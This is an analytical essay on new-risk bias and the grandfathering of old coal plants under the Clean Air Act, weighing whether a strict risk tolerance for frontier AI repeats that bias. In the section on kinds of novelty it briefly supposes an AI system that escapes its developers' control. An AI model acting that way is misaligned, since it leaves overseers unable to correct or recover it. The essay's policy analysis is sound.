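# New-risk bias, grandfathering and the case against a strict risk tolerance for AI

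## The objection and the terms it uses

Regulators often hold new things to stricter standards than old ones. Under the American Clean Air Act, a coal boiler already running when the standards for new plants took effect could keep operating without meeting them, while a cleaner boiler built to replace it had to comply. The cost of complying gave owners a reason to keep the dirtier boiler.

*Grandfathering* is the practice of exempting what already exists from a rule that applies to what comes later. Critics of health and environmental regulation, the lawyer Peter Huber among them in the early 1980s, saw a more general fault behind such cases: *new-risk bias*, the stricter treatment of a hazard because it is new and not because it is more harmful. The complaint extends easily to artificial intelligence. Some researchers want governments to let frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose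 models of the day) proceed only if its developers show that the probability of catastrophe is very low, in absolute terms. Call such a rule a *strict AI tolerance*, and call the argument that it repeats new-risk bias the *consistency objection*. It has four premises:

1. Rules are stricter on new hazards than on old ones of equal or greater harm.
2. The difference is a mistake, because novelty does not warrant it and because it leaves people worse off.
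3. A strict AI tolerance is a case of this mistake.
4. The remedy is to relax the rule for the new hazard, not to tighten the rule for the old one.

The conclusion is that governments should not adopt a strict AI tolerance, or should loosen it if they have one.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. To check whether the law is harder on new hazards, one can compare what it requires of a reactor and of a coal plant with the deaths each causes. Whether this treatment is a mistake is partly an empirical question, since economists can estimate whether strict entry rules kept dirty plants running and how many people died as a result. But whether ignorance about a hazard is itself a reason for caution is a question for decision theory, which those estimates cannot settle. Showing that AI fits the pattern requires facts about AI and about the motive for a strict rule, which may be the size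 of the feared harm rather than its novelty. Finally, a regulator can make two unequal rules equal by changing either one, so proof of unequal treatment does not establish which one to change.

The objection needs all four premises. Someone can accept everything the critics say about coal boilers but deny that AI resembles them, or accept the resemblance too and conclude that regulators should have been stricter with the boilers.

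### Risk tolerance, risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A *risk tolerance* is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept from an activity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an example from American aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A type of airliner that logs ten million flight-hours a year would meet this limit if it averaged no more than one such failure a century.

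The aviation figure is the probability of a particular harm per unit of exposure, and a comparison between industries goes wrong if the harm, the probability or the unit changes unnoticed. British nuclear regulation, another example from Koessler and colleagues, uses the risk of death to a member of the public. That risk is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Neither number is directly comparable with one in a billion per flight-hour, so anyone arguing from consistency has to convert the figures to common terms before calling one industry's rule stricter than another's.

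These numbers measure only harm, and whoever sets them takes benefits into account when choosing the number. Koessler and colleagues list the choices involved: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in both. Two industries may therefore have different tolerances without inconsistency if one gives society more benefit for the risk it imposes or can reduce that risk more cheaply. For AI, this reasoning could support either a looser or a stricter tolerance, because the promised benefits and the feared harms are both unusually large.

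A *risk threshold* is a limit of this kind written down for use in decisions, as a probability and a severity of harm. Many writers treat the term as a synonym for risk tolerance. An AI risk threshold might require that the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* is defined by what a model can do. For example, a developer might commit to stronger safeguards if a model can break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help.

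A capability is only a proxy for risk, since the same hacking skill is more dangerous where there are many attackers and defences are poor. But a laboratory can test for a capability, whereas estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe remain highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk it will accept. It would then model the pathways from a capability to a harm, find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and work out which safeguards would bring the risk back under it. After that, it would rely mainly on the capability test. They add that risk thresholds should inform decisions but should not, for now, be the sole basis of a strict decision rule. A strict risk tolerance for AI is such a rule, so supporting risk thresholds does not yet mean supporting a strict tolerance.

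### Proposals for a strict AI tolerance

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gives the most explicit figure. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, then an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

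The multiple deserves less trust than the principle. It implies a present risk of about one in a thousand, yet the same article reports much higher guesses from heads of AI companies, with 25 per cent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell cited engineers in February 2026 who put the risk at 60 or 70 per cent, and said that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Against one in ten million, those engineers' estimates give a factor of six or seven million. The units also differ, because the nuclear limit is a yearly rate for a plant, while the figures for AI are guesses about the whole venture over no stated period. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel, told Mint that she did not expect "doom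 and gloom in the next five years".

Still, Russell's number is less severe than it looks when measured in expected deaths. If, for illustration, a meltdown kills 10,000 people, a reactor with a one in ten million yearly chance of meltdown causes an expected 0.001 deaths a year, and 400 such reactors cause 0.4. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a yearly chance of between one in 100 million and one in a billion comes to between 8 and 80 expected deaths. On these figures, the proposal is more lenient towards AI than the nuclear standard is towards reactors. A defender of the consistency objection can reply that expected deaths leave out AI's possible benefits, or that nuclear standards are themselves too strict. The second reply applies the charge of new-risk bias to reactors, and neither shows that Russell's figure is strict merely because AI is new.

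Other versions of the demand give no number. In Handelsblatt's interview *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell describes a proposal to allow artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) to exist only once it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. Asked what rules he would impose on companies, he said that they must prove their systems safe and beneficial, but he conceded that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. He repeated the demand in September 2026 in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, arguing that slowing development down is the wrong idea and that companies should instead face a barrier they may cross only after demonstrating the necessary safety properties, as makers of aeroplanes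 and medicines already must.

Like the numerical version, these versions put the burden of proof on the developer, so a developer who cannot say how likely a catastrophe is does not pass by default. That requirement may matter more in practice than the choice between one in 100 million and one in a billion, because nobody can currently show that either limit is met.

Risk tolerance also need not be one number for everything. In February 2026, Russell himself urged governments through NDTV to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". Experts seem to lean the same way. In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The proposal to set a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks averaged −0.67, among the five lowest scores.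 The statement that a company should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold averaged 1.49, among the five highest. But further examination is much less strict than prohibition, and the low score for a single threshold may reflect a wish for several tiers as much as doubt about strictness.

### What developers do now

A strict risk tolerance for AI remains largely a proposal. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and that developers must show they meet it. For AI, she found mainly self-governance by companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that AI developers most often express acceptable risk through capability thresholds rather than the likelihood and severity of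 harm. Developers also increasingly rely on *marginal risk*, the risk that a new system adds to a stated baseline, but they disagree about which baseline to use. Some use human performance, and others use their own previous model or a competitor's.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria and found that no company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. A few stated one of the two. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but neither gave the probability it would accept. The law does not always set a tolerance either. California's SB-53, as Stelling and colleagues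 describe it, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so the company writes much of the standard that the state enforces.

As a result, critics of a strict tolerance cannot show that a developer's stated tolerance is tighter than the one for coal or chemicals, and advocates cannot show how far it falls short of the one for reactors.

In the AI debate, the appeal to consistency is more often an argument for strictness. Writers on AI safety have collected the low failure probabilities that engineers must meet elsewhere (the American bridge code aims at roughly one failure in 4,300 over a 75-year service life) and ask why a technology that might kill everyone should face a looser standard. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports a recent example, a former OpenAI safety lead who wants "layers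 of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before each release of a frontier model. One of Stelling and colleagues' scoring criteria is whether a company justifies significant departures from the risk norms of other industries. All twelve companies scored zero, as would be expected given that none had stated a tolerance to compare. Under the guidance for that criterion, a company needs a justification, such as a cost-benefit analysis, only when it accepts *more* risk than aviation or nuclear power does. The criterion therefore treats the older industries' norms as the right starting point, which a critic of new-risk bias disputes, at least for nuclear power.

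### New hazards, new sources and new entrants

The word "new" has three meanings in these arguments. A *new hazard* is a kind of harm not seen before, a *new source* is another cause of a known harm, and a *new entrant* is a firm that arrives later than its competitors. Something can be new in one of these senses but not the others. Civil nuclear power was a new hazard in the 1950s. A reactor of familiar design ordered today is a new source, even if the utility that orders it has been in business for a century. In AI, a model that helps criminals write fraudulent emails is a new source of fraud. A system that escapes its developers' control and cannot be recovered would be a new hazard. A start-up that trains a model no more capable than those already on sale is only a new entrant.

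The distinction matters because the possible excuses for strictness differ. When a hazard is new, regulators may ask for a *novelty premium*, which is extra strictness justified, if at all, by how little anyone knows about the hazard. That argument doesn't apply to a new boiler that emits less of the same sulphur dioxide as the old one. A stricter rule for the new boiler usually results in *new source bias*, the advantage that old plants or products gain over their replacements when only the replacements must meet the standard. When only the firm is new, its date of arrival is no evidence of how dangerous its product is, although established firms may welcome a rule that treats it as evidence. Because the coal boiler is purely a new source, what happened to coal plants is good evidence about AI only to the extent that AI is also a new source of familiar harms.

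## How new hazards came to face stricter rules than old ones

Peter Huber, then a Supreme Court law clerk with a doctorate in mechanical engineering, made an early and detailed case for the objection's first premise, that rules are stricter for new hazards than for old ones that are equally or more harmful. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) argued that Congress had given American regulators two aims that often conflict. One was to reduce the risks people already lived with, such as driving, mining coal or breathing city air. The other was to keep out technologies, such as nuclear power and artificial food additives, that might bring new risks.

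Each aim came with its own procedure. Under *standard setting*, a firm can operate until an agency shows that it is causing harm and orders a change. Under *screening*, a firm must show that what it proposes is safe and get permission before it starts. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, sets standards, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens. Huber thought the choice of procedure depended mostly on age. Congress had agencies set standards for old products and screen new ones, and where a single agency handled both, its statute usually made the same distinction. Chemistry does not explain the choice, because OSHA and the FDA deal with chemically similar poisons.

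### What each procedure demands

The agency has to act first under standard setting, which applies to old products, while the firm has to act first under screening, which applies to new ones. If an agency is slow or short of staff, old products therefore stay on the market and new ones stay off it.

The burden of proof also differs, as the benzene case of 1980 shows. OSHA had found it slow and difficult to set a standard for each workplace carcinogen, so it drew up a policy that barred employers from introducing any chemical known to cause cancer in test animals unless they could prove that exposure to it was safe. Its new limit on benzene, an industrial solvent, reflected the same thinking. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. As Huber reads the decision, the Court required OSHA to show that its standard would reduce a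 "significant risk", rather than requiring employers to show that their workplaces were safe. He thought this made sense for OSHA but would have been extraordinary for the FDA, which can reject a food additive merely because it knows too little about it.

Suppose studies of a chemical are consistent with anywhere from zero to fifty deaths a year, so nobody can prove that it is dangerous or that it is safe. If the chemical is already in use, a standard-setting agency has to leave it alone, but if it is new, a screening agency can keep it out. The two procedures would lead to the same decision about a chemical that clearly kills thousands or clearly kills no one, so they differ most when the evidence is weakest.

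Screening also makes the applicant pay for the evidence, whereas a standard-setting agency pays for its own. Huber gives the example of a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will license it. If the manufacturer stands to make only $19 million from selling the pesticide, it would lose $1 million by applying, so it never submits the product, even if it is completely safe. The EPA has refused nothing, and nobody outside the firm learns that the product could have existed. The firm's calculation also leaves out any benefit to farm workers from replacing a more poisonous pesticide. The example understates the deterrent because it assumes approval is certain. A firm that puts its chance of approval at 80 per cent would need to make $25 million from an approved product just to cover the tests.

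Fixed costs of this kind favour big products. Licensing one 1,000-megawatt power station costs less than licensing two of 500 megawatts, and a pesticide that kills many kinds of insect recovers the cost of its tests sooner than one that kills a single pest. Huber thought this was why reactors were getting bigger and pesticides less specific. Standard-setting agencies, by contrast, focus on the largest sources of harm, where one rule achieves the most, and may never regulate a small producer of an unusual risk.

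When a product must be screened before it can be sold, delay hurts the applicant, because its research spending earns nothing while its patents run down. If a product would be worth $30 million on going on sale in five years, and the firm discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, it is worth about $18.6 million today. That is less than the pesticide tests cost. But delay helps an existing firm facing a new standard, because the firm need not comply while litigation continues.

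Huber put most weight on whether a statute makes regulators consider cost at all. In the cotton-dust case, *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), textile manufacturers asked the Supreme Court to strike down an OSHA standard because the agency had not justified it by a cost-benefit analysis. They lost because the statute required only that a standard be "feasible". But the Court took "feasible" to mean that the capital cost must not threaten the industry as a whole, which Huber considered a generous limit. By OSHA's estimate, as he reports it, the standard would leave about 15 per cent of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease caused by cotton dust. The FDA would be very unlikely to approve a food additive that caused similar harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not have to consider the economic loss when it withheld a licence, and even where a screening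 statute called for costs to be weighed against benefits, the applicant usually had to prove both.

### Why Congress treated them differently

One defence of this arrangement is that regulators know less about new hazards. Huber rejected it because people in the field lack information even about asbestos and wood fires. But gaps in knowledge about asbestos do not show that a chemical synthesised last year is equally well understood. He was also sceptical of the idea that legislators react more strongly to rare catastrophes than to common killers, because old technologies cause rare catastrophes too. He found a little more merit in the economist Robert Crandall's suggestion that established industrial regions use such rules against newer regions.

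Huber's explanation was that Congress thinks society gives up less by excluding a unit of new risk than by removing a unit of old risk. When an agency tightens the rules on an existing product, owners complain about paying for new equipment, and customers complain about losing something they are used to. Excluding a new product forgoes only the benefits it would have brought, so nobody loses anything they already have. Manufacturers avoid the field, and consumers do not know what they have missed. Huber thought Congress's belief was plainly wrong. Patients who wait years for a drug that doctors abroad already prescribe are worse off, whether or not they know it.

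If Huber is right, screening should loosen where the people who would benefit from a new product know who they are and can organise. His own writings show some sign of this. In 1983 Congress had just passed the Orphan Drug Act, which subsidised and simplified the licensing of drugs for very rare diseases. Later, in the Manhattan Institute's *Who Will Protect Us from Our Protectors?*, Huber mentioned exceptions to the normal approval process for experimental AIDS drugs, though he insisted that they were rare. In both cases the patients almost certainly knew that they stood to benefit from new drugs.

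Huber also described how strict rules can lead to stricter ones. Vague anxiety about a product leads to a strict rule, the public infers from the rule that the product must be dangerous, and support for still stricter rules grows. He thought early regulation was especially prone to this because, without a record of injuries, there is little to correct an overestimate of the danger. Benefits are also hard to foresee at that stage. People who campaigned against vaccination a century before he wrote were probably not thinking about the eradication of smallpox.

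### Substitutes and comparative regulation

Huber argues that regulating new hazards more strictly than old ones makes people less safe. This argument depends on a further claim, that most new products "substitute for" existing risks rather than add to them. If a rule blocks the substitute, people keep using whatever it would have replaced.

One of Huber's examples was the FDA's ban on drinks bottles made of acrylonitrile plastic, which leached small amounts of a carcinogen into the drink. The alternative was glass, and before plastic bottles arrived, exploding glass bottles had caused tens of thousands of injuries a year in the United States. The FDA had no legal power to consider which bottle was more dangerous. Huber complained that it also couldn't approve a new sweetener simply because it was safer than saccharin.

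Whether a safer new product reduces total harm depends on how much it displaces the old one. Let *a* be the harm from one unit of the new product, *b* the harm from one unit of the old, and *s* the share of the new product's sales that would otherwise have gone to the old one. Admitting the new product reduces total harm when *a* is less than *s* times *b*. A product half as harmful as its rival must therefore take more than half of its sales from that rival to reduce total harm. If most of its buyers would have bought neither, total harm rises even though each unit is safer. Huber in effect claimed that *s* is usually close to one, and he supported this with well-chosen examples but no measurements.

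Huber's remedy was to have one agency regulate all the products that serve the same purpose and compare their risks. A single authority for electric power, for instance, would compare coal with uranium. The old product would serve as the benchmark, because showing that one sweetener is safer than another is much easier than showing that either is safe. Huber limited the proposal to new products meant to replace existing ones. A technology with no existing counterpart has no benchmark, so regulators cannot use this method to decide how much risk it may impose.

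The following year, in *The Market for Risk*, Huber went further and proposed letting producers of the same physical harm trade with one another. A nuclear plant could release slightly more radiation if its owner paid local dentists to cut the radiation from their X-ray machines by a larger amount. He quoted estimates that saving one life cost $3,600 by reducing radiation from X-ray machines and about $1 billion by improving the disposal of civilian nuclear waste.

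Figures like these are good evidence that regulation was inconsistent, but weaker evidence that newness was the cause. In the same list, OSHA's asbestos standard costs $200,000 per life saved and its benzene standard costs $18 million. That is a ninety-fold difference, although both substances had been in industrial use for generations.

### Objections to comparing risks

Huber was surprised by how much opposition he met. When some critics told him that nobody can measure these risks, he replied that regulating them would then be futile. His reply works against someone who thinks no risk is measurable, but not against someone who trusts the estimates for glass bottles and doubts those for a technology nobody has yet used.

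A more popular objection was that risks are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be compared on a common scale. On this view, a death from cancer is not interchangeable with a death from a fall, a catastrophe is worse than scattered accidents that kill the same number of people, and it matters who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. Huber answered that an agency with limited resources would be paralysed if it respected every such distinction, and that under the existing rules paralysis lets old risks in and keeps new ones out. He added in 1984 that the existing rules did not deliver fairness anyway, since the wealthy and well educated still bore little risk and the poor a great deal. Both answers concern the practical consequences of drawing these distinctions and leave open whether the distinctions are real.

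Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, argued that some of them are. The two law professors wrote about "public risks", Huber's category of man-made hazards that are centrally or mass-produced, widely spread and largely beyond the control of those exposed. They observed that experts tend to equate risk with the expected number of deaths a year, while lay people also care whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe, whether they chose to face it, whether its effects are reversible and whether it threatens future generations. In the psychological studies they cite, lay people's rankings of risk agreed only loosely with their own estimates of deaths, so ignorance of the numbers did not fully explain why they disagreed with experts.

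Gillette and Krier describe a choice between two actions. One has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people scattered across the country. The other has a 1 in 1,200 chance of nearly obliterating a city of 100,000. The first has more expected deaths, 100 compared with about 83, but Gillette and Krier think a rational person could choose it because the second could destroy a community as well as its members.

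This complicates the phrase "equal or greater harm" in premise 1. Two hazards with the same expected deaths may not be equally harmful, and if the new one is more likely to kill many people at once, a stricter rule for it is not necessarily new-risk bias. But the lay list also includes unfamiliarity, and a defender of strict rules cannot use it in the same way, because counting newness itself as part of the harm makes the premise false by definition.

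Gillette and Krier also disputed Huber's view of institutions. By the mid-1980s Huber was criticizing courts as well as statutes. He held that juries punish unfamiliar technologies and that judges should defer to expert agencies. Gillette and Krier replied that, even if verdicts are harsh, most victims of public risks never get to court. Their injuries may appear decades after exposure, be small for each person, and be hard to trace to a cause. A lawyer who would have to spend $500,000 on a case and would receive a quarter of the award will refuse it unless the expected recovery exceeds $2 million. Firms may therefore pay too much in the few cases that go to trial and still face too little liability overall.

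Gillette and Krier expected a similar problem in agencies. Producers are few, organised and well supplied with data, while potential victims are many and scattered, so officials hear more from producers. They conceded that an official who licenses drugs may be too cautious, since a visible side effect brings more blame than an invisible lost benefit. But they thought steady pressure from producers would weaken this caution over time. They called their conclusions about the courts tentative, and claimed to have shown only that Huber's side had not proved its case.

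This is a good reason not to judge strictness by a statute's text alone, since an agency can require applicants to prove safety and then accept weak proof. But premise 1 is about relative strictness, and producers of old products lobby too. They have factories, employees and customers to support their lobbying, which a firm that hasn't sold anything yet often lacks. Pressure from producers could well make agencies lenient to all firms, and most lenient to established ones.

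### Whether new products are safer because agencies screen them

Huber wrote in 1983 that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace", which, if true, makes it seem perverse to screen them more strictly. But he could observe mainly the new products that had passed screening, and they may have been safer because the screening worked.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose firms develop 100 new products, half of which would cause one death a year each and half nine, for an average of five. The old products they compete with cause four each. An agency approves all the safer new products and stops 45 of the 50 dangerous ones. The 55 that reach the market cause 95 deaths a year, or about 1.7 each. These new products are much safer than the old ones only because the agency screened them, but anyone comparing 1.7 with 4 would conclude that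 the agency is unnecessary.

Some of the evidence for this objection comes from Huber's own side. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Regressive Incentives* (1986), he wrote that new technologies are safer on average than those they displace and, in the same sentence, that regulators scrutinize them much more closely. *Redistributing Risk* (1985), in the magazine Regulation, endorsed his substitution claim and gave the example of new power stations, which it said are built to stricter standards and usually on more remote sites. New stations are therefore safer than old ones partly because of the rules that Huber wanted to relax.

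The selection objection does not refute Huber's argument. An agency sometimes has good evidence that a new product is safer than the one on sale but keeps it out because the statute forbids the comparison. The general safety record of new products is irrelevant to that case. The objection does undermine the inference from the record of screened products to what would happen without screening. Comparing places with different rules is a better test, and Huber listed drugs that Europeans could take five to ten years before Americans. But such a list needs to include failures as well as successes, and he granted that the American system had prevented a disaster like the one in Europe, where the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

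### Sunstein's version

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein restated the complaint in 1990 in "Paradoxes of the Regulatory State". He defined a paradox as a regulatory strategy that defeats its own purpose, and listed strict regulation of new risks among several examples. Another was writing statutes so stringent that officials hesitate to enforce them and end up regulating too little.

Sunstein focused on incentives, whereas Huber dwelt on procedure and a national loss of nerve about technology. Sunstein was particularly concerned with new source bias, in which stricter rules for new sources can prolong old hazards. His argument requires fewer assumptions than Huber's because it applies even when old and new plants emit the same pollutant, so it doesn't depend on any judgement about unfamiliar hazards. His conclusion was also milder, since he regarded self-defeating rules as design mistakes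 that better statutes could correct, while Huber suspected that regulation in advance of harm had gone too far altogether.

### How far the first premise holds

Premise 1 is a largely accurate description of how American statutes allocated burdens when Huber wrote. The pattern appeared in the rules on food, drugs, pesticides, chemicals, air pollution and nuclear power, and in the benzene case the Supreme Court held an agency to its burden of proof.

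Age was not the only factor that decided which procedure applied. In one of Huber's own examples, regulators set standards for cars but screen aircraft. Powered flight was eighty years old in 1983 and still faced screening, while a car maker could sell a new model without advance approval of its safety. Huber's account also no longer describes pesticide or chemical regulation exactly, because Congress ordered a new review of older pesticides in 1988 and in 2016 required the EPA to evaluate chemicals already in use.

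The claim about equal or greater harm is the weaker part of the premise. A new product can face a harder procedure without being less dangerous than its rival. Comparing their dangers requires an estimate of the harm from each, made product by product, and Huber offered striking examples but no survey. Those examples show that the safer product is sometimes treated more strictly, but not how often.

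On Huber's explanation, legislators spare old products because changing them would upset voters and firms that lobby. This favour towards established products would produce the same statutes even if no legislator feared new ones, so Congress may not have been objecting to newness itself.

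## Grandfathering of old coal plants under the Clean Air Act

Economists have studied this preference for established products most closely in coal-fired power stations. Old and new boilers emit the same pollutant, so coal is a good test of one half of premise 2, the claim that treating new things more strictly leaves people worse off.

### How an exemption keeps an old plant running

Suppose an old plant produces a unit of power at a cost of 30 and emits 10 units of pollution. A new plant would produce the same power for 28, including construction, and emit 4. Without regulation, the owner replaces the old plant and emissions fall to 4. Now suppose the government requires new plants to cut their emissions to 1, which raises their cost to 33. The old plant is exempt and now cheaper, so the owner keeps it and emissions stay at 10 instead of falling to 4.

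The result depends on costs and demand. If the rule had raised the new plant's cost only to 29.5, the owner would still have replaced the old one. If a new plant had cost 31 even before the rule, the owner would have kept the old one with or without the rule. And if demand is growing so fast that the utility must build another plant anyway, the rule works as intended and cuts that plant's emissions from 4 to 1.

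Old plants also wear out. If the old plant's cost rises by 0.5 a year, it reaches 33 after six years, and the owner then builds the new plant. During those six years, emissions under the strict rule are 10 a year instead of 4, an excess of 36 in total. Afterwards they are 1 a year instead of 4, so offsetting the excess takes another 12 years. The strict rule therefore reduces cumulative emissions only after it has been in effect for 18 years.

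Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, gives the general theory of *vintage-differentiated regulation*, meaning rules whose stringency depends on when the regulated thing entered service. Grandfathering is the extreme case. In his model, a machine costs more to maintain each year, and its owner runs it until that yearly cost equals the yearly revenue it earns after other costs. In a competitive industry, a machine's lifetime earnings just repay its purchase price. If a rule makes new machines more expensive, nobody buys one until revenues have risen enough to cover the higher price. Owners of existing machines earn the higher revenue without having paid the higher price, so it pays to maintain those machines for longer.

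A simple example shows the rough size of the effect. If there is no interest, and maintenance costs nothing at first and rises by 1 each year, a machine that runs for *T* years earns *T*²/2 over its life. One priced at 450 therefore has to run for 30 years to cover its price. If pollution controls add a quarter to the price, it has to run for about 33.5 years. This estimate is cautious for coal. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites government estimates that pollution controls make up 20 to 27 per cent of the capital cost of a boiler with full sulphur controls, which means they add 25 to 37 per cent to the cost of the rest of the boiler. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the controls.

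An exemption can raise pollution in three ways. The old plant may stay open longer, run for more hours each year, and emit more per hour than it would if the rule applied to it. It may run for more hours because grid operators generally use the plants that are cheapest to run first, and sulphur controls raise running costs by using electricity and chemicals. A new plant with controls may therefore stand idle at night while an old plant without them keeps running. Stavins cites a 1993 study by Stanton that found this pattern among American coal plants.

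### The rules for new plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to New Source Performance Standards, which limited large new boilers to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat from coal. The standards applied to boilers whose construction began after 1971, and owners could meet them by burning low-sulphur coal.

Amendments in 1977 went further and introduced *New Source Review*, under which a company needs a permit before it builds a major source of pollution or substantially modifies one. According to Bialek and colleagues, a power company's new boiler also had to remove up to 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide that its fuel would otherwise release, or 70 per cent if the coal was already very clean. Companies could no longer comply just by switching to lower-sulphur coal, so in practice every new coal boiler needed a *scrubber*, a device that removes sulphur dioxide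 from the exhaust gas. This requirement suited regions that mined high-sulphur coal.

The EPA estimated in 2003 that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install and between $0.8 million and $2 million a year to operate. Getting a permit for a new coal boiler took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014. In counties that failed federal air quality standards, a company generally also had to pay for an offsetting cut in emissions somewhere else.

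Utility boilers were exempt from all this if their construction had started before 18 September 1978, but they still faced some regulation. States had to bring their air within federal limits and could restrict old plants to do so, though their requirements were usually weaker than those of New Source Review. From 1995 a national trading programme also required power plants of any age, at first only the largest, to hold a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted.

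Congress did not expect the exemption to matter for long, because legislators assumed that a coal plant lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee told a hearing that most of the 200 plants then more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. Bialek and colleagues calculate that over 40 per cent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, who wrote the best-known book attacking the exemption, call it the statute's "tragic flaw" in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016). The survival of so many boilers does not prove that the exemption kept them running, because Congress may have underestimated how long a well-maintained boiler can last.

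In September 2025 the EPA announced plans to propose a change to New Source Review in 2026. The change would let companies start work, before they have a permit, on parts of a site that emit nothing. This would shorten the wait for a new plant. But the emission limits for new plants would stay the same and still not apply to old ones, so old plants would keep most of their advantage.

### When an old plant becomes a new one

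An owner can replace a plant piece by piece, so a law that exempts old plants must define when a changed plant counts as new. Under New Source Review, a plant loses its exemption if its owner makes a "major modification" that increases emissions, but routine maintenance and repair do not count. The *modification trigger* is the degree of change at which an exempt source counts as new.

A loose trigger lets an owner rebuild a plant and keep the exemption. Bialek and colleagues cite documents from a lawsuit against Duke Energy, in which a company representative admitted that some of its exempt plants had deteriorated so far by the late 1980s that they were often or always out of service. Normally Duke would have scrapped them. Instead, between 1988 and 2000, it replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, even where the new parts cost several times as much as the whole generating unit had cost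 originally. (Some of that multiple is presumably inflation.)

A tight trigger discourages worthwhile improvements. Suppose an owner could spend $20 million on more efficient equipment and save $3 million a year on coal. That may be a good investment, but not if the owner must then also install a $100 million scrubber. Stavins explains that a plant that burns less coal per unit of power is cheaper to run, so the operator runs it for more hours, and its yearly emissions may go up. The law can then treat the work as a major modification, even if total emissions in the region fall because dirtier plants run less.

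For about two decades the government hardly enforced the trigger. In 1999 it began to bring cases against utilities that it accused of passing off major upgrades as routine maintenance. Shi-Ling Hsu, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, later counted settlements in which nine large electricity companies agreed to spend $3.9 billion on pollution controls. According to Bialek and colleagues, 275 boilers lost their exemption through such settlements between 1999 and 2015.

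Economists used this change in enforcement to study the trigger. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that tougher enforcement reduced capital spending at the plants most vulnerable to it, but had no discernible effect on their other inputs or their emissions. So owners held back investment to avoid the trigger, as critics had predicted, but the study did not find the increase in pollution that critics had feared. Perhaps the cancelled projects would not have made the plants any cleaner. Or the lost investment may have raised emissions while the threat of enforcement lowered them by a similar amount. Another study that Bialek and colleagues cite found that plants cut their emissions when they were likely to become targets of enforcement.

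The finding of no effect on emissions concerns the trigger and does not settle whether the exemption itself kept old plants in service. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram's 2006 draft, reported "suggestive evidence" that plants operated for longer in the areas with the strictest environmental rules.

### How much longer exempt boilers ran

Bialek and colleagues tried to measure all three channels at once. Using records of 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants between 1985 and 2017, they compared the boilers that New Source Review had exempted with those it covered. A simple comparison is misleading because the exempt boilers were older and smaller, so they ran for fewer hours and were more likely to have retired. The researchers therefore controlled for age, size, location, ownership, fuel prices and each state's sulphur rules, which they collected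 from regulations going back to the 1970s.

Some boilers later lost their exemption. An owner would risk losing it only for a boiler worth upgrading, so counting these boilers as regulated would have made the regulated group look healthier than it was. The researchers therefore classified each boiler by its original status.

On average, the exemption was associated with about 787 more operating hours (33 days) a year and a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of retirement each year. Exempt boilers also emitted 2.05 more pounds of sulphur dioxide per megawatt of capacity for each hour they ran.

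A difference of 1.5 percentage points in the annual retirement rate accumulates over time. The paper describes it as an 84 per cent reduction from the average rate, which implies an average of about 1.8 per cent. At that rate, about 70 out of 100 boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with about 94 if the exemption cuts the rate to 0.3 per cent.

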